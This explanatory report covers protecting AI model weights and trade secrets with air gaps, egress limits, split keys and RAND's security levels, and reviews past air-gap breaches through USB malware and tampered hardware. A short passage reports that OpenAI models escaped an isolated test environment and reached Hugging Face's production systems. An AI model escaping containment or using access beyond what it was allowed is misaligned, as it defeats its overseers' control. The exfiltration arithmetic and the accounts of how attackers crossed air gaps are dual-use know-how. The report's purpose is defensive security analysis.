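# Protecting AI model weights and trade secrets with air gaps and knowledge confined to staff

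## What is there to steal, and who would try?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build models, which are programs whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training rather than on rules written by programmers. Those numbers, called model weights, are worth stealing. So is algorithmic insight, which is a technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems, whether it exists as code, as a document or in someone's memory. Both can be trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret.

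Developers can protect such secrets with two methods much older than the AI industry. One is the air gap, which means that a machine or network has no network connection to the outside, so data moves in or out only on physical media or through a controlled device. The other is to confine know-how to a few employees. Some of this know-how is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have not written down and often cannot write down in full. An AI developer has to guard both files and ideas, and an air gap suits a large file kept in one place but does much less to protect an idea that an engineer can remember.

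### Model weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has an architecture (its fixed mathematical structure) and weights (the numbers that fill in that structure). Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them, using a huge body of text, until the model predicts text well. Engineers then save the weights in a file. Anyone with that file, suitable hardware and the software to run it can use the model.

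One multiplication gives the size of that file:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, which fits on one portable drive. Developers can choose how precisely to store each number. At 16 bits, or two bytes, the same model takes up 2 terabytes; at 4 bits it takes up half a terabyte, usually with some loss of accuracy. A thief who finds several versions on a company's servers may well prefer the smallest.

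RAND, an American policy research organisation, assumed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that frontier models (the most capable of their time) take up terabytes and would keep growing. It considered their size an advantage for the defender, because unauthorised copying of a very large file is easier to notice and block. That advantage holds on a monitored network, but not against someone who can walk out with the drive.

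The defender also benefits because few people need to read the file itself, since most uses of a model need only its answers. A company can therefore keep the weights on a few servers and let people use them through software that returns answers and makes the weights hard to copy.

### Algorithmic insights

Know-how is harder to define. The fullest attempt is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also a RAND study. Its definition covers any new technique, method or design know-how that makes AI systems materially better, for instance cheaper to train, more capable or easier to deploy. It excludes weights, raw data and computing hardware. It also excludes ideas that are already public, except where a company has built its own implementation of them.

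They sort insights by stage of development. Training-time insights include new architectures, methods of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. Post-training insights improve an existing model, usually at low cost. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. Examples include storing weights at 4 bits and having a small model draft text that a large one checks.

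Four properties decide how hard an insight is to guard:

- **Size.** A few lines of pseudocode fit in one person's memory. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines does not.
- **Access.** Some secrets can stay within a small research team, but many techniques are useless until engineers across the company apply them, and each of those engineers is a possible leak.
- **Medium.** An insight may live in source code, a design document, a slide deck or someone's mind, and this determines which kinds of theft can reach it.
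- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from the product. Once a developer releases a model that visibly reasons before it answers, rivals know that the idea works, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace at all.

An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before a better technique replaces it or someone else discovers it independently. The lead it gives can last from weeks to years. Spending heavily on secrecy makes little sense for an idea that rivals are about to find anyway.

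Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much data it takes up. Their example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, whose central idea is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The example is hypothetical, since Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and it rests on what workshop participants said rather than on a count of actual leaks. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes, roughly one three-hundred-millionth of a terabyte, which is too little for a limit on data leaving a building to catch.

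### What a thief gains

Stolen weights give a thief a usable model at once, without the expense of training it. RAND cited 2024 estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, put the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, because the published training costs leave out talent and infrastructure. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal it.

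A thief who runs the model privately also escapes supervision. According to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), when developers publish weights openly, users can run the models on their own or rented machines, which makes misuse harder to monitor. The same is true of stolen weights. Once copies circulate, the developer cannot take them back. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

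A thief can't run a stolen insight, but can use it to improve several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine someone obtaining the core techniques of RLHF before researchers described them publicly. The thief would not have had a new model immediately, but could have made every later language model of their own more useful.

Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. At that rate, a single technique that halves the computing power needed gives a head start equal to about eight months of the whole field's progress.

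A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to benefit from stolen algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of what algorithms can do for a company with less hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, and analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Clever methods helped DeepSeek get more out of that hardware, but a small group without it could not have done the same.

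Different thieves should therefore want different things. A criminal group with no data centre gains more from weights, unless it can sell an insight to somebody better equipped. A rival laboratory, or a state that supports one, may prefer the insight, because it already has the means to use it and will want to build its own next model. A thief who takes the weights may also learn some of the techniques used to make them.

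### Three things that "in employees' heads" can mean

Secrets "in employees' heads" may mean remembered facts, unwritten skills or restricted documents, and each kind leaks differently.

A remembered fact might be the best ratio of training data to model size, or that a promising approach failed. Anyone who knows it can reveal it in a sentence, either deliberately or in casual conversation, and searching staff as they leave can't detect it.

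Tacit knowledge is harder to steal. An experienced engineer may recognize in the first hours of a training run that something is going wrong, yet be unable to explain how they know. A thief cannot copy that knowledge from a server, and a hidden microphone will pick up only fragments of it. The practical way to get it is to hire the engineer or have them train somebody else.

Sometimes a secret that "only five people know" is written in a document that only those five may open. Because the secret is stored on a machine and not just in their heads, an intruder who takes over one of the five accounts can read it.

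A single insight often exists in all these forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a training recipe that exists as code, internal documentation and developers' knowledge, so a thief could steal the code or the document, or get someone to reveal the recipe in conversation. They therefore decline to assign a fixed set of protections to each type of insight.

Companies can also underestimate how many people know a secret. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites people familiar with the company's practices who said that anybody at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states.

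### Five classes of attacker

Whether a protection is good enough depends on who is attacking. In 2024 RAND proposed a scale that pairs five classes of attacker, ranked by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), with five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level is meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. The scale covered only weights until 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to insights and kept the attacker classes unchanged.

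| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | Typical actors | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: likely stops them |
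| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations such states care about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

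The budgets are for a single operation, and they understate what a state brings to it. An intelligence agency has already paid for its tools, infrastructure and access to communications networks, so adding a target costs it little. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They reserve OC5 for a handful of operations, so the threat a company faces depends partly on how badly a government wants what it has.

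Insiders fit awkwardly into RAND's classes of attacker. A disgruntled researcher has far less money than a crime syndicate but starts with legitimate access to what the syndicate is trying to reach. RAND put the two in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures differ.

The 2026 study uses separate levels of defence for weights (WSL) and insights (ISL). Each insight level includes the measures of the corresponding weight level and adds others. A company that thinks thieves are more likely to go after its weights may aim for, say, WSL4 and ISL2. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works from day to day, with measures such as shielded rooms and limits on staff travel.

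All of this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the 2024 study, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 for theirs. RAND's specialists agreed much more closely about what the three weaker classes of attacker could do than about the two strongest, so the scale is least certain for the most dangerous attackers. RAND describes its benchmarks, the lists of measures for each level, as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company that meets every benchmark for level 3 has reason to think it could stop a criminal syndicate, but it cannot be certain.

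The public record of attempts is short and mixed. In October 2026 Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other firms, reported that intruders had used its internal credentials to enter customer accounts. In some cases they reached datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). The same month, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven. NDTV reported that a court filing describes his regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. US agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training their own models on the answers of American ones, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

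Confirmed thefts of weights are rarer. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases were known when Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked five American developers in 2026 for data on attempts to steal their weights. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that states have not tried, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

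## Can model weights be kept off the network and still be used?

A model can run without the internet, with its weights, chips and software all in one locked building. How much a developer loses by disconnecting it depends on who needs its answers and how often someone has to change the model. A developer loses little by keeping a stored backup offline. A model that serves the public cannot be completely air-gapped, because it has to receive users' questions and send back answers.

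### How an offline store works

At level 4 of RAND's scale of defences, weights are stored on servers used for nothing else. Staff remove parts that could send data out, such as cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and antennas, and remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. These servers may still have a few tightly controlled connections. Level 5 allows no connections except for production copies, which are used to answer users. Armed guards protect the area, nobody works on the system alone, and staff inspect every device, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, replaced cables and bugs.

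Data such as training text, code and software updates still has to get into a sealed network. A company can send it in through a data diode, a device that can physically pass data in only one direction, without opening a way out. A typical design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so the receiving side has nothing to transmit with. The receiving side also can't report that a file arrived damaged, so the sender has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once. RAND recommends diodes for a different purpose, carrying monitoring logs to a separate isolated network, where an intruder who takes over the servers can't edit them.

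A one-way device keeps secrets from leaking but doesn't screen incoming data. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of defences against a state's top-priority operations, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose holding all external data in a staging area physically separate from internal systems, where software screens it and people review what the software flags. They concede that nobody can yet reliably detect material written to corrupt or manipulate an AI model, so the screening gives only limited protection against it.

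Exports need more care. RAND would make them rare, have several people review each one, and put the data on encrypted, easily destroyed media that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that means a disc of 10 gigabytes or less, so someone who abused one approved export could take at most 1 percent of the file. RAND would also cap everything that leaves, in whatever form, at 50 gigabytes a month. That cap is surprisingly loose for a model of this size. It allows 600 gigabytes a year, more than a complete copy of the model at 4 bits per parameter, so the reviewers would have to catch any theft that stays under the cap.

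A thief who gets a drive still needs the key that decrypts it. If one employee holds that key, the thief can bribe or threaten that employee, so the company splits the key. A simple method is to generate a random string as long as the key, combine the two bit by bit, and give one person the random string and another person the result. Either piece alone is useless, but together they restore the key. Thiergart and colleagues list split keys as one way to ensure that two people approve any operation on the weights. If a holder loses a piece, the key can't be restored. RAND's level 5 allows no recovery system for such keys, because it would be another way in, so a company that loses a key loses the data for good. This is less likely if any three of five holders can rebuild the key.

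Finally, the company logs who requested each transfer, who approved it, what the medium held and the size of the transfer. Recording the size matters because an insider could take a model out over many transfers, in pieces that each look harmless.

These measures don't help if the network isn't actually isolated. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, found a path to the internet and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. RAND suggests testing for such paths by planting software in the protected setup that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an outside address. If it ever succeeds, the network has a connection its owners didn't know about.

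### Archives, research and training

A retired model or a backup is easy to keep offline because it needs nothing from outside. Isolating it requires some drives and a guarded room, and delays anyone who wants the file back. But RAND points out that thieves can steal a model if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Thiergart (2025) said in a conference talk (*Security*) that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. An offline archive therefore protects a model from theft only once the developer has removed all other copies, and until then its main use is to keep the developer from losing the model.

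Research is harder because researchers want to look inside the model and change it, but much of this work doesn't require giving them the weights file. RAND proposes that a company could offer a small set of reviewed functions, such as one that passes an input through the model and returns the last layer's output. Even simple functions need scrutiny. If a function returns a single weight, a program can call it a trillion times and collect them all.

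Researchers who need to run their own code could do so on a server with a tight limit on its output. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. It also suggests a more convenient quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts. The ceiling matters because the quotas add up, and a thief who controlled all 50 could take a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model in ten months.

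The most flexible arrangement is a sealed room with an isolated network, where engineers can do whatever they like with the weights but cannot bring electronic devices in or out. RAND considers this promising, though expensive and hard to scale, and would admit at most 50 people. It notes that many tools for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, fit none of its arrangements because they give the user full access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues are stricter: they would ban interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights and require staff to test and cryptographically sign all code before it ran there. Researchers could no longer change a line and see the result seconds later, at least in experiments that touch the weights directly. Other experiments could run elsewhere on the isolated network under looser rules.

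RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company can secure its weights only by cutting that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

The sealed room also relies on people being unable to carry much out in their memory or on paper. That is a safe assumption for a trillion weights, but not for an insight a researcher can remember.

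Training suits isolation because a training run takes in a lot of data but needs to send out very little. RAND expected developers at level 5 to train on a completely isolated network. GPT-4's training data was rumoured to exceed 10 terabytes, and a one-way link of 10 gigabits per second would deliver 10 terabytes in a little over two hours. Screening that much text would take far longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also mentions air gaps in a draft on AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, quotes the draft as calling for "sometimes physical air-gapping" to keep training data untainted, which is a reason to isolate training even if a developer isn't worried about theft.

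Isolation does constrain where the chips can be. Machines that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates, and a full set of updates can be about as large as the model. This is routine inside one building. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave, their term for a group of machines with direct access to the weights, to a single facility, and would require any transfer above its bandwidth limit to go on encrypted physical media. They accept that this may make training across several sites infeasible. The one workaround they mention, which they call speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning in which sites synchronise once a day by exchanging drives. The constraint would most affect a developer that cannot get enough electricity or chips at one location.

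Isolating the network also causes smaller problems. At RAND's level 5, engineers are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical failure, so expensive hardware may sit idle while they find another way. A developer that wants to train a model to use websites would have to build copies or imitations of them inside the network.

### Serving people who are somewhere else

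A developer can keep its master copy offline and still serve the public from other machines, but those machines hold the same weights. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

RAND proposes a device similar to a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant hardware that organisations use to guard their most valuable cryptographic keys. The AI version would hold the weights in a sealed enclosure, run the model there and send out only answers. It would allow some fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) but have no function for copying the weights out. A company could load the device inside the isolated network and then carry it to a data centre. RAND knew of no working example. A large model runs across many chips that have to exchange data quickly, and each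 exchange is another place to attack.

Chips with confidential computing partly achieve this. They decrypt data only inside a protected area of the chip, so someone who has taken over the rest of the computer should not be able to read it. Thiergart and colleagues still saw gaps in March 2026. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and chip makers do not claim that their hardware withstands physical attacks. Thiergart had earlier called it an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model at all at level 5.

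A model can be kept off the internet and still serve a closed group of users. In May 2024 Microsoft switched on a model based on GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, in a cloud with no connection to the internet. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that it runs on a special network that only the US government can reach. The project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in principle use the model. Microsoft kept it static, so that it could read the files users gave it but not learn from them. A Microsoft executive said it was the first time a major language model had run fully cut off from the internet. The agencies still had to test and accredit the system when Microsoft announced it.

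So a model can be isolated and still be used every day if its users are already on the isolated network. But Microsoft was protecting the agencies' questions and documents, and the secrecy of the weights was at most a side benefit. OpenAI went on serving GPT-4 to the public from connected machines, where a thief could still try to reach the weights. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) similarly recommends air-gapped AI for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure because an organisation that runs a model on its own isolated network keeps control of its data. Such a system protects the files of a bank or ministry that buys it, but it also places another copy of the developer's weights on the buyer's premises.

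### How much can a limit on outgoing data do?

Developers that have to stay connected can at least slow a thief down. An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. The time needed to move a file out is:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

The 8 is there because file sizes are in bytes and network speeds in bits. For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula gives:

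| Outgoing speed | 1 terabyte (8 bits per parameter) | 0.5 terabytes (4 bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 13 kilobits per second | 20 years | 10 years |

The last row corresponds to RAND's level 4, which limits all network output each year to a small fraction of the weights' size, such as 5 percent. RAND wants hardware to enforce this limit, for instance through cables that cannot carry more, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit.

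These times probably overstate how long a theft would take. A thief may settle for a 4-bit copy. Many large models also consist of separate components called experts, only some of which are used for any given word, and part of the file might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful portion is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut the 20 years in the table to two or less.

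A limit on the transfer rate only has to hold until somebody notices the theft. If a company is confident that it would detect a theft within 30 days, it needs to keep the rate for a 1-terabyte file below about 3 megabits per second, or 0.3 with RAND's tenfold discount. This calculation depends on the 30-day estimate being right. It also applies only to weights, because even at 13 kilobits per second, a page of text gets out in two seconds.

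The bigger difficulty is that a popular service has to send out a great deal of data. Suppose a developer's models together produce one million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. That is 4 megabytes a second of legitimate traffic, or 1 terabyte in about 2.9 days. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 5 percent of the size of a 1-terabyte model per year, customers would use up the allowance in three and a half hours. A thief who can disguise pieces of the weights as answers could therefore send them out under any cap on total traffic that is high enough to serve customers.

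The company can check the content of what leaves as well as the amount. RAND suggests that outside connections to the weights run through simple, specialised hardware that can accept requests for answers but cannot run arbitrary programs. It also suggests monitoring for large amounts of output that is unreadable to humans. A thief could hide the data in ordinary-looking sentences, but these would carry less data, so the theft would take longer.

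Dividing the cap also helps. At a limit of 100 tokens a second for each account, a single account would need about 79 years to receive 1 terabyte, though a thief with a thousand accounts would need 29 days. The cap can also be divided among servers. If the million tokens a second come from 1,000 machines, each with its own copy of the model and its own cap, a thief who controls one machine needs almost eight years. A thief who controls all of them and takes a different piece from each again needs only 2.9 days. Divided caps therefore work well against an intruder who controls a few accounts or machines, but badly against one who has taken over the whole serving system, which is what a well-funded state would try to do.

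RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The amount of data that different uses send out suggests that each side could be right about a different use. A strict cap would barely hinder a research cluster that sends out a few charts and test scores, but a public service could not function under the same cap.

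### What developers say they do

The best-known report of offline storage at an AI company is from July 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security. OODA Loop's digest of that report, *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, attributes the account to several unnamed people close to the company.

OpenAI now stores much of its proprietary technology in isolated, offline environments, according to Design & Reuse, a semiconductor trade site. It also has a "deny-by-default egress policy", which means that its systems cannot connect to the internet unless someone has specifically approved the connection. Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks its being watched* (2025) also lists the two measures separately. Unlike an offline machine, a machine under a deny-by-default policy is still on a network, and software enforces the policy. An attacker who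 takes over an administrator's account may be able to change the policy, and one who finds an approved destination may be able to send data through it.

Other summaries merge these measures or make them sound broader. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* describes a single measure that keeps internal systems offline unless they receive approval for internet access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI air-gapped "portions" of its infrastructure. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI develops sensitive projects in offline environments. Storing finished material offline is a small burden for a company, but developing a model offline would require it to do the research and training in isolation. The more modest version, in which OpenAI stores some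 of its technology offline, fits better with a company that also has to run a public service, but none of these accounts specifies whether "technology" includes weights or only code and documents.

The motive is also disputed. According to OODA Loop, one person close to OpenAI's security team said the company became much more rigorous because DeepSeek released a rival model, which came after OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation. The Decoder reports that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment and not a response to any specific incident. If distillation was the trigger, offline storage and a block on outgoing connections do little to prevent it, because the copier uses answers that OpenAI sends out deliberately.

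OpenAI's undated statement *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security* describes hardware-backed security, strong cryptography and "zero-trust architecture", in which no machine gets access merely because it is on the company's network. It does not mention offline storage, so that claim still depends on the unnamed sources in press reports. The omission isn't evidence against those reports, since companies have good reason not to publish such details.

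*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures that Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is a level on the company's own scale and differs from RAND's level 3, although both aim mainly at attackers below the level of a state. Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls. One requires employees who need access to the weights to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the access expires after a limited time. Another allows only approved programs to run on company devices. At the time, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks.

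The egress limits are the unusual part. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a shorter statement, calls them "preliminary" and says the company expects to lower them over time, until taking the weights out before anyone notices becomes very difficult. Anthropic gives no figures, so outsiders can't apply the formula above to its limits. It does report that setting limits had a side benefit, because staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. The longer document says that confining weights to air-gapped networks may eventually be necessary, and that egress limits help the company prepare for that.

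Anthropic says ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets, but not states that target Anthropic specifically or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. The standard also covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people with no access to systems that process the weights. An employee who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard. The two-person rule still makes theft harder for that employee, but Anthropic does not claim that it would be enough. Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they could already do. That reasoning concerns misuse of the model and does not address the commercial value of the weights to a rival.

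All of this comes from Anthropic's own account. The company says outside auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, and it admits it was still working through exceptions and bypasses. It requires equivalent controls from partners that run its models in their own data centres, so the protection of its weights depends partly on those partners.

Thiergart's rough outside estimate in the same month was that most leading developers were finishing RAND's level 2 and moving towards level 3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of level 4, and that some were well behind. She said this was her own assessment and that the companies do not publish such information.

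The evidence for 2026 is clearer about plans than practice, and it does not establish whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind keeps the weights of its best models offline today. Anthropic's revised safety policy includes "moonshot R&D" on information security among its public goals, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, but this is a research goal rather than a working control. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced new security protocols in August after the Hugging Face incident. Thiergart and colleagues' draft design for an air-gapped network aims to give developers the option of using one by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the design, though the draft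 notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

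## How have attackers crossed air gaps?

Governments and armed forces kept their most sensitive computers off outside networks long before AI companies considered it, but spies have reached some of those computers. None of the cases below involved model weights, but they show where air gaps tend to fail.

An outsider who wants to steal a model from an isolated network has to get malicious software in and get the data out, and the size of the model file makes the second step much harder. A saboteur only has to get the software in, because software that wrecks a machine doesn't need to send anything back. An employee who already works on the network only has to get the data out.

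### USB drives

The best-known breach of an air gap was an act of sabotage using Stuxnet, a worm (malware that spreads by copying itself) that security researchers found in 2010. It reached new computers on USB drives. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* reports that the security company Symantec analyzed the worm and found that a software flaw let it run from an infected drive without anyone launching it, and that it targeted one particular industrial control system. Stuxnet led to the destruction of numerous centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, according to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, which repeats the common belief that American and Israeli teams were responsible.

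Symantec and the Russian security company Kaspersky later traced the worm's earliest known infections to five organisations in Iran outside the Natanz plant, several of which supplied or worked on industrial control systems. Their engineers could have unknowingly carried the worm into the plant on drives and laptops. An AI developer with an isolated data centre would also depend on outside firms, for instance to service its chips and cooling, and an attacker could target those firms first.

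Espionage is the closer precedent for stealing weights. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware for attacking air-gapped networks, spanning 15 years. All were for spying, though at least one also had a sabotage component. All used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and more than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on autorun, a Windows feature that starts a program when someone plugs in a drive.

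In most cases the attackers worked remotely. They infected an internet-connected computer in the target organisation, often by email, and waited for someone to carry a drive from it to the isolated network. The rarer attacks involved no connected computer, which suggests that the attackers had someone on site to plug in the drive and collect it afterwards. About half of the 17 could only bring data out, while the others also let the attackers send in new commands.

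ESET's review covers only malware that defenders have caught, so it may miss some of what attackers do. Security companies find much of the malware they study through reports that their products send from customers' machines, and isolated machines send no such reports. Several of the 17 frameworks in the review were active for years before anyone exposed them. All 17 targeted Windows. AI training clusters generally run Linux, so an attacker would need different tools for the cluster itself, although the office computers where staff prepare drives may well run Windows.

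In 2024 ESET described in detail how a group it calls GoldenJackal used this remote method. The group attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021, and a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. In ESET's reconstruction of the 2019 attack, a USB drive first carried malware from a connected computer to an isolated one, probably disguised as a folder so that the user would open it. The drive brought back a description of the isolated computer, and malware on the connected computer sent this description to the attackers. They then sent more programs, which the drive carried in on its next trip, and the stolen files had to come out on another. Someone at the embassy therefore had to carry a drive across the gap at least four times without noticing anything wrong.

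Parts of ESET's account of GoldenJackal are inferred. ESET did not find out how the group infected the first computer, and it didn't observe the component that must have copied files from the isolated machine onto the drive. It did find a tool on the connected computer that collected files from the drive and sent them out. ESET considers it unusual that one group built two separate toolsets for air-gapped systems in five years. It doesn't attribute the group to any state.

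In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a newer toolset that works on the same principle. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. One component uses removable drives to relay commands and stolen data in both directions. Another hides the user's files on a drive and replaces them with malicious shortcuts that have the same names. Park describes what the tools can do but does not report a confirmed theft from an isolated network.

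The same campaign included a program that records keystrokes, sound and video. It sends its recordings to the attackers over a network, so it suits the networked computers around an isolated one. If an engineer explains a training technique aloud near one of these networked computers, the attackers can learn it without crossing the air gap.

These tools are much better suited to stealing documents than models. APT37's spreading tool skips any drive with less than 2 gigabytes free. If a drive could secretly carry 2 gigabytes of stolen data each time it left the isolated network, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take 500 trips, or about two years at one trip per working day. A 4-bit copy would take half as long. A document describing how the developer trained the model would take one trip.

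A recent Japanese case shows how an infected drive can get into a classified network. In February 2025, Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force found malware on a USB drive that one of its regional headquarters had used since April 2024. The defence minister said in June 2026 that the malware could copy itself but had no function for sending data out, according to @IT's *陸自USBからマルウェア検知 防衛省の運用ルール未徹底が明らかに* (2026). The military had found no evidence that the malware had spread or that data had leaked. Its rules required a virus check before every use of a USB drive, but staff had not always done these checks.

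Leaked internal documents suggest a more serious problem in the Japanese military. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) summarises a Nikkei Asia investigation that linked the drives to Chinese hacking operations. According to a Taiwanese account of the Nikkei reporting, 聯合新聞網's *隨身碟藏中國病毒 自衛隊系統遭侵入1年未察覺*, six of eight drives carried the malware, and staff had plugged them into more than 50 of the headquarters' roughly 480 computers. Nearly half of those computers were on closed systems that handled highly classified information. The antivirus software did not scan USB drives, and an officer could not explain why.

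The official and leaked accounts differ on how dangerous the malware was, but neither documents a theft. Staff routinely used USB drives because they had to move data between the open and closed systems for their work. An AI developer that isolates its research network would create the same need, unless it provides another way to bring data in.

### Equipment altered before delivery

The malware may have been on the Japanese drives before the military got them. According to 聯合新聞網, the drives were counterfeits with a cheap memory card in place of the proper chip, and the force's cyber unit thought someone could have planted the malware during assembly. In September 2026 the force announced that a service member had brought in the infected drive and that it could not determine how the drive had been obtained, according to Jiji Press' *Malware-Infected USB Brought in by GSDF Member*. A deliberate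 attack through a supplier is therefore possible but unproven.

An organisation that allows only approved drives still has to trust the software on them. Kaspersky's *A new attack on secure USB drives* (2024) describes a drive that a government body in Southeast Asia developed to move files between machines in sensitive environments. Attackers inserted malicious code into the program that controls access to the drive. The code stole confidential files from the drive's protected section and spread to other drives of the same type.

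The clearest evidence of altered deliveries is an internal document from the US National Security Agency (NSA), written in 2010 and published by journalists in 2014. It describes how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installed surveillance implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that the NSA had also used tiny radio transmitters, hidden in USB plugs and circuit boards, to reach computers with no internet connection.

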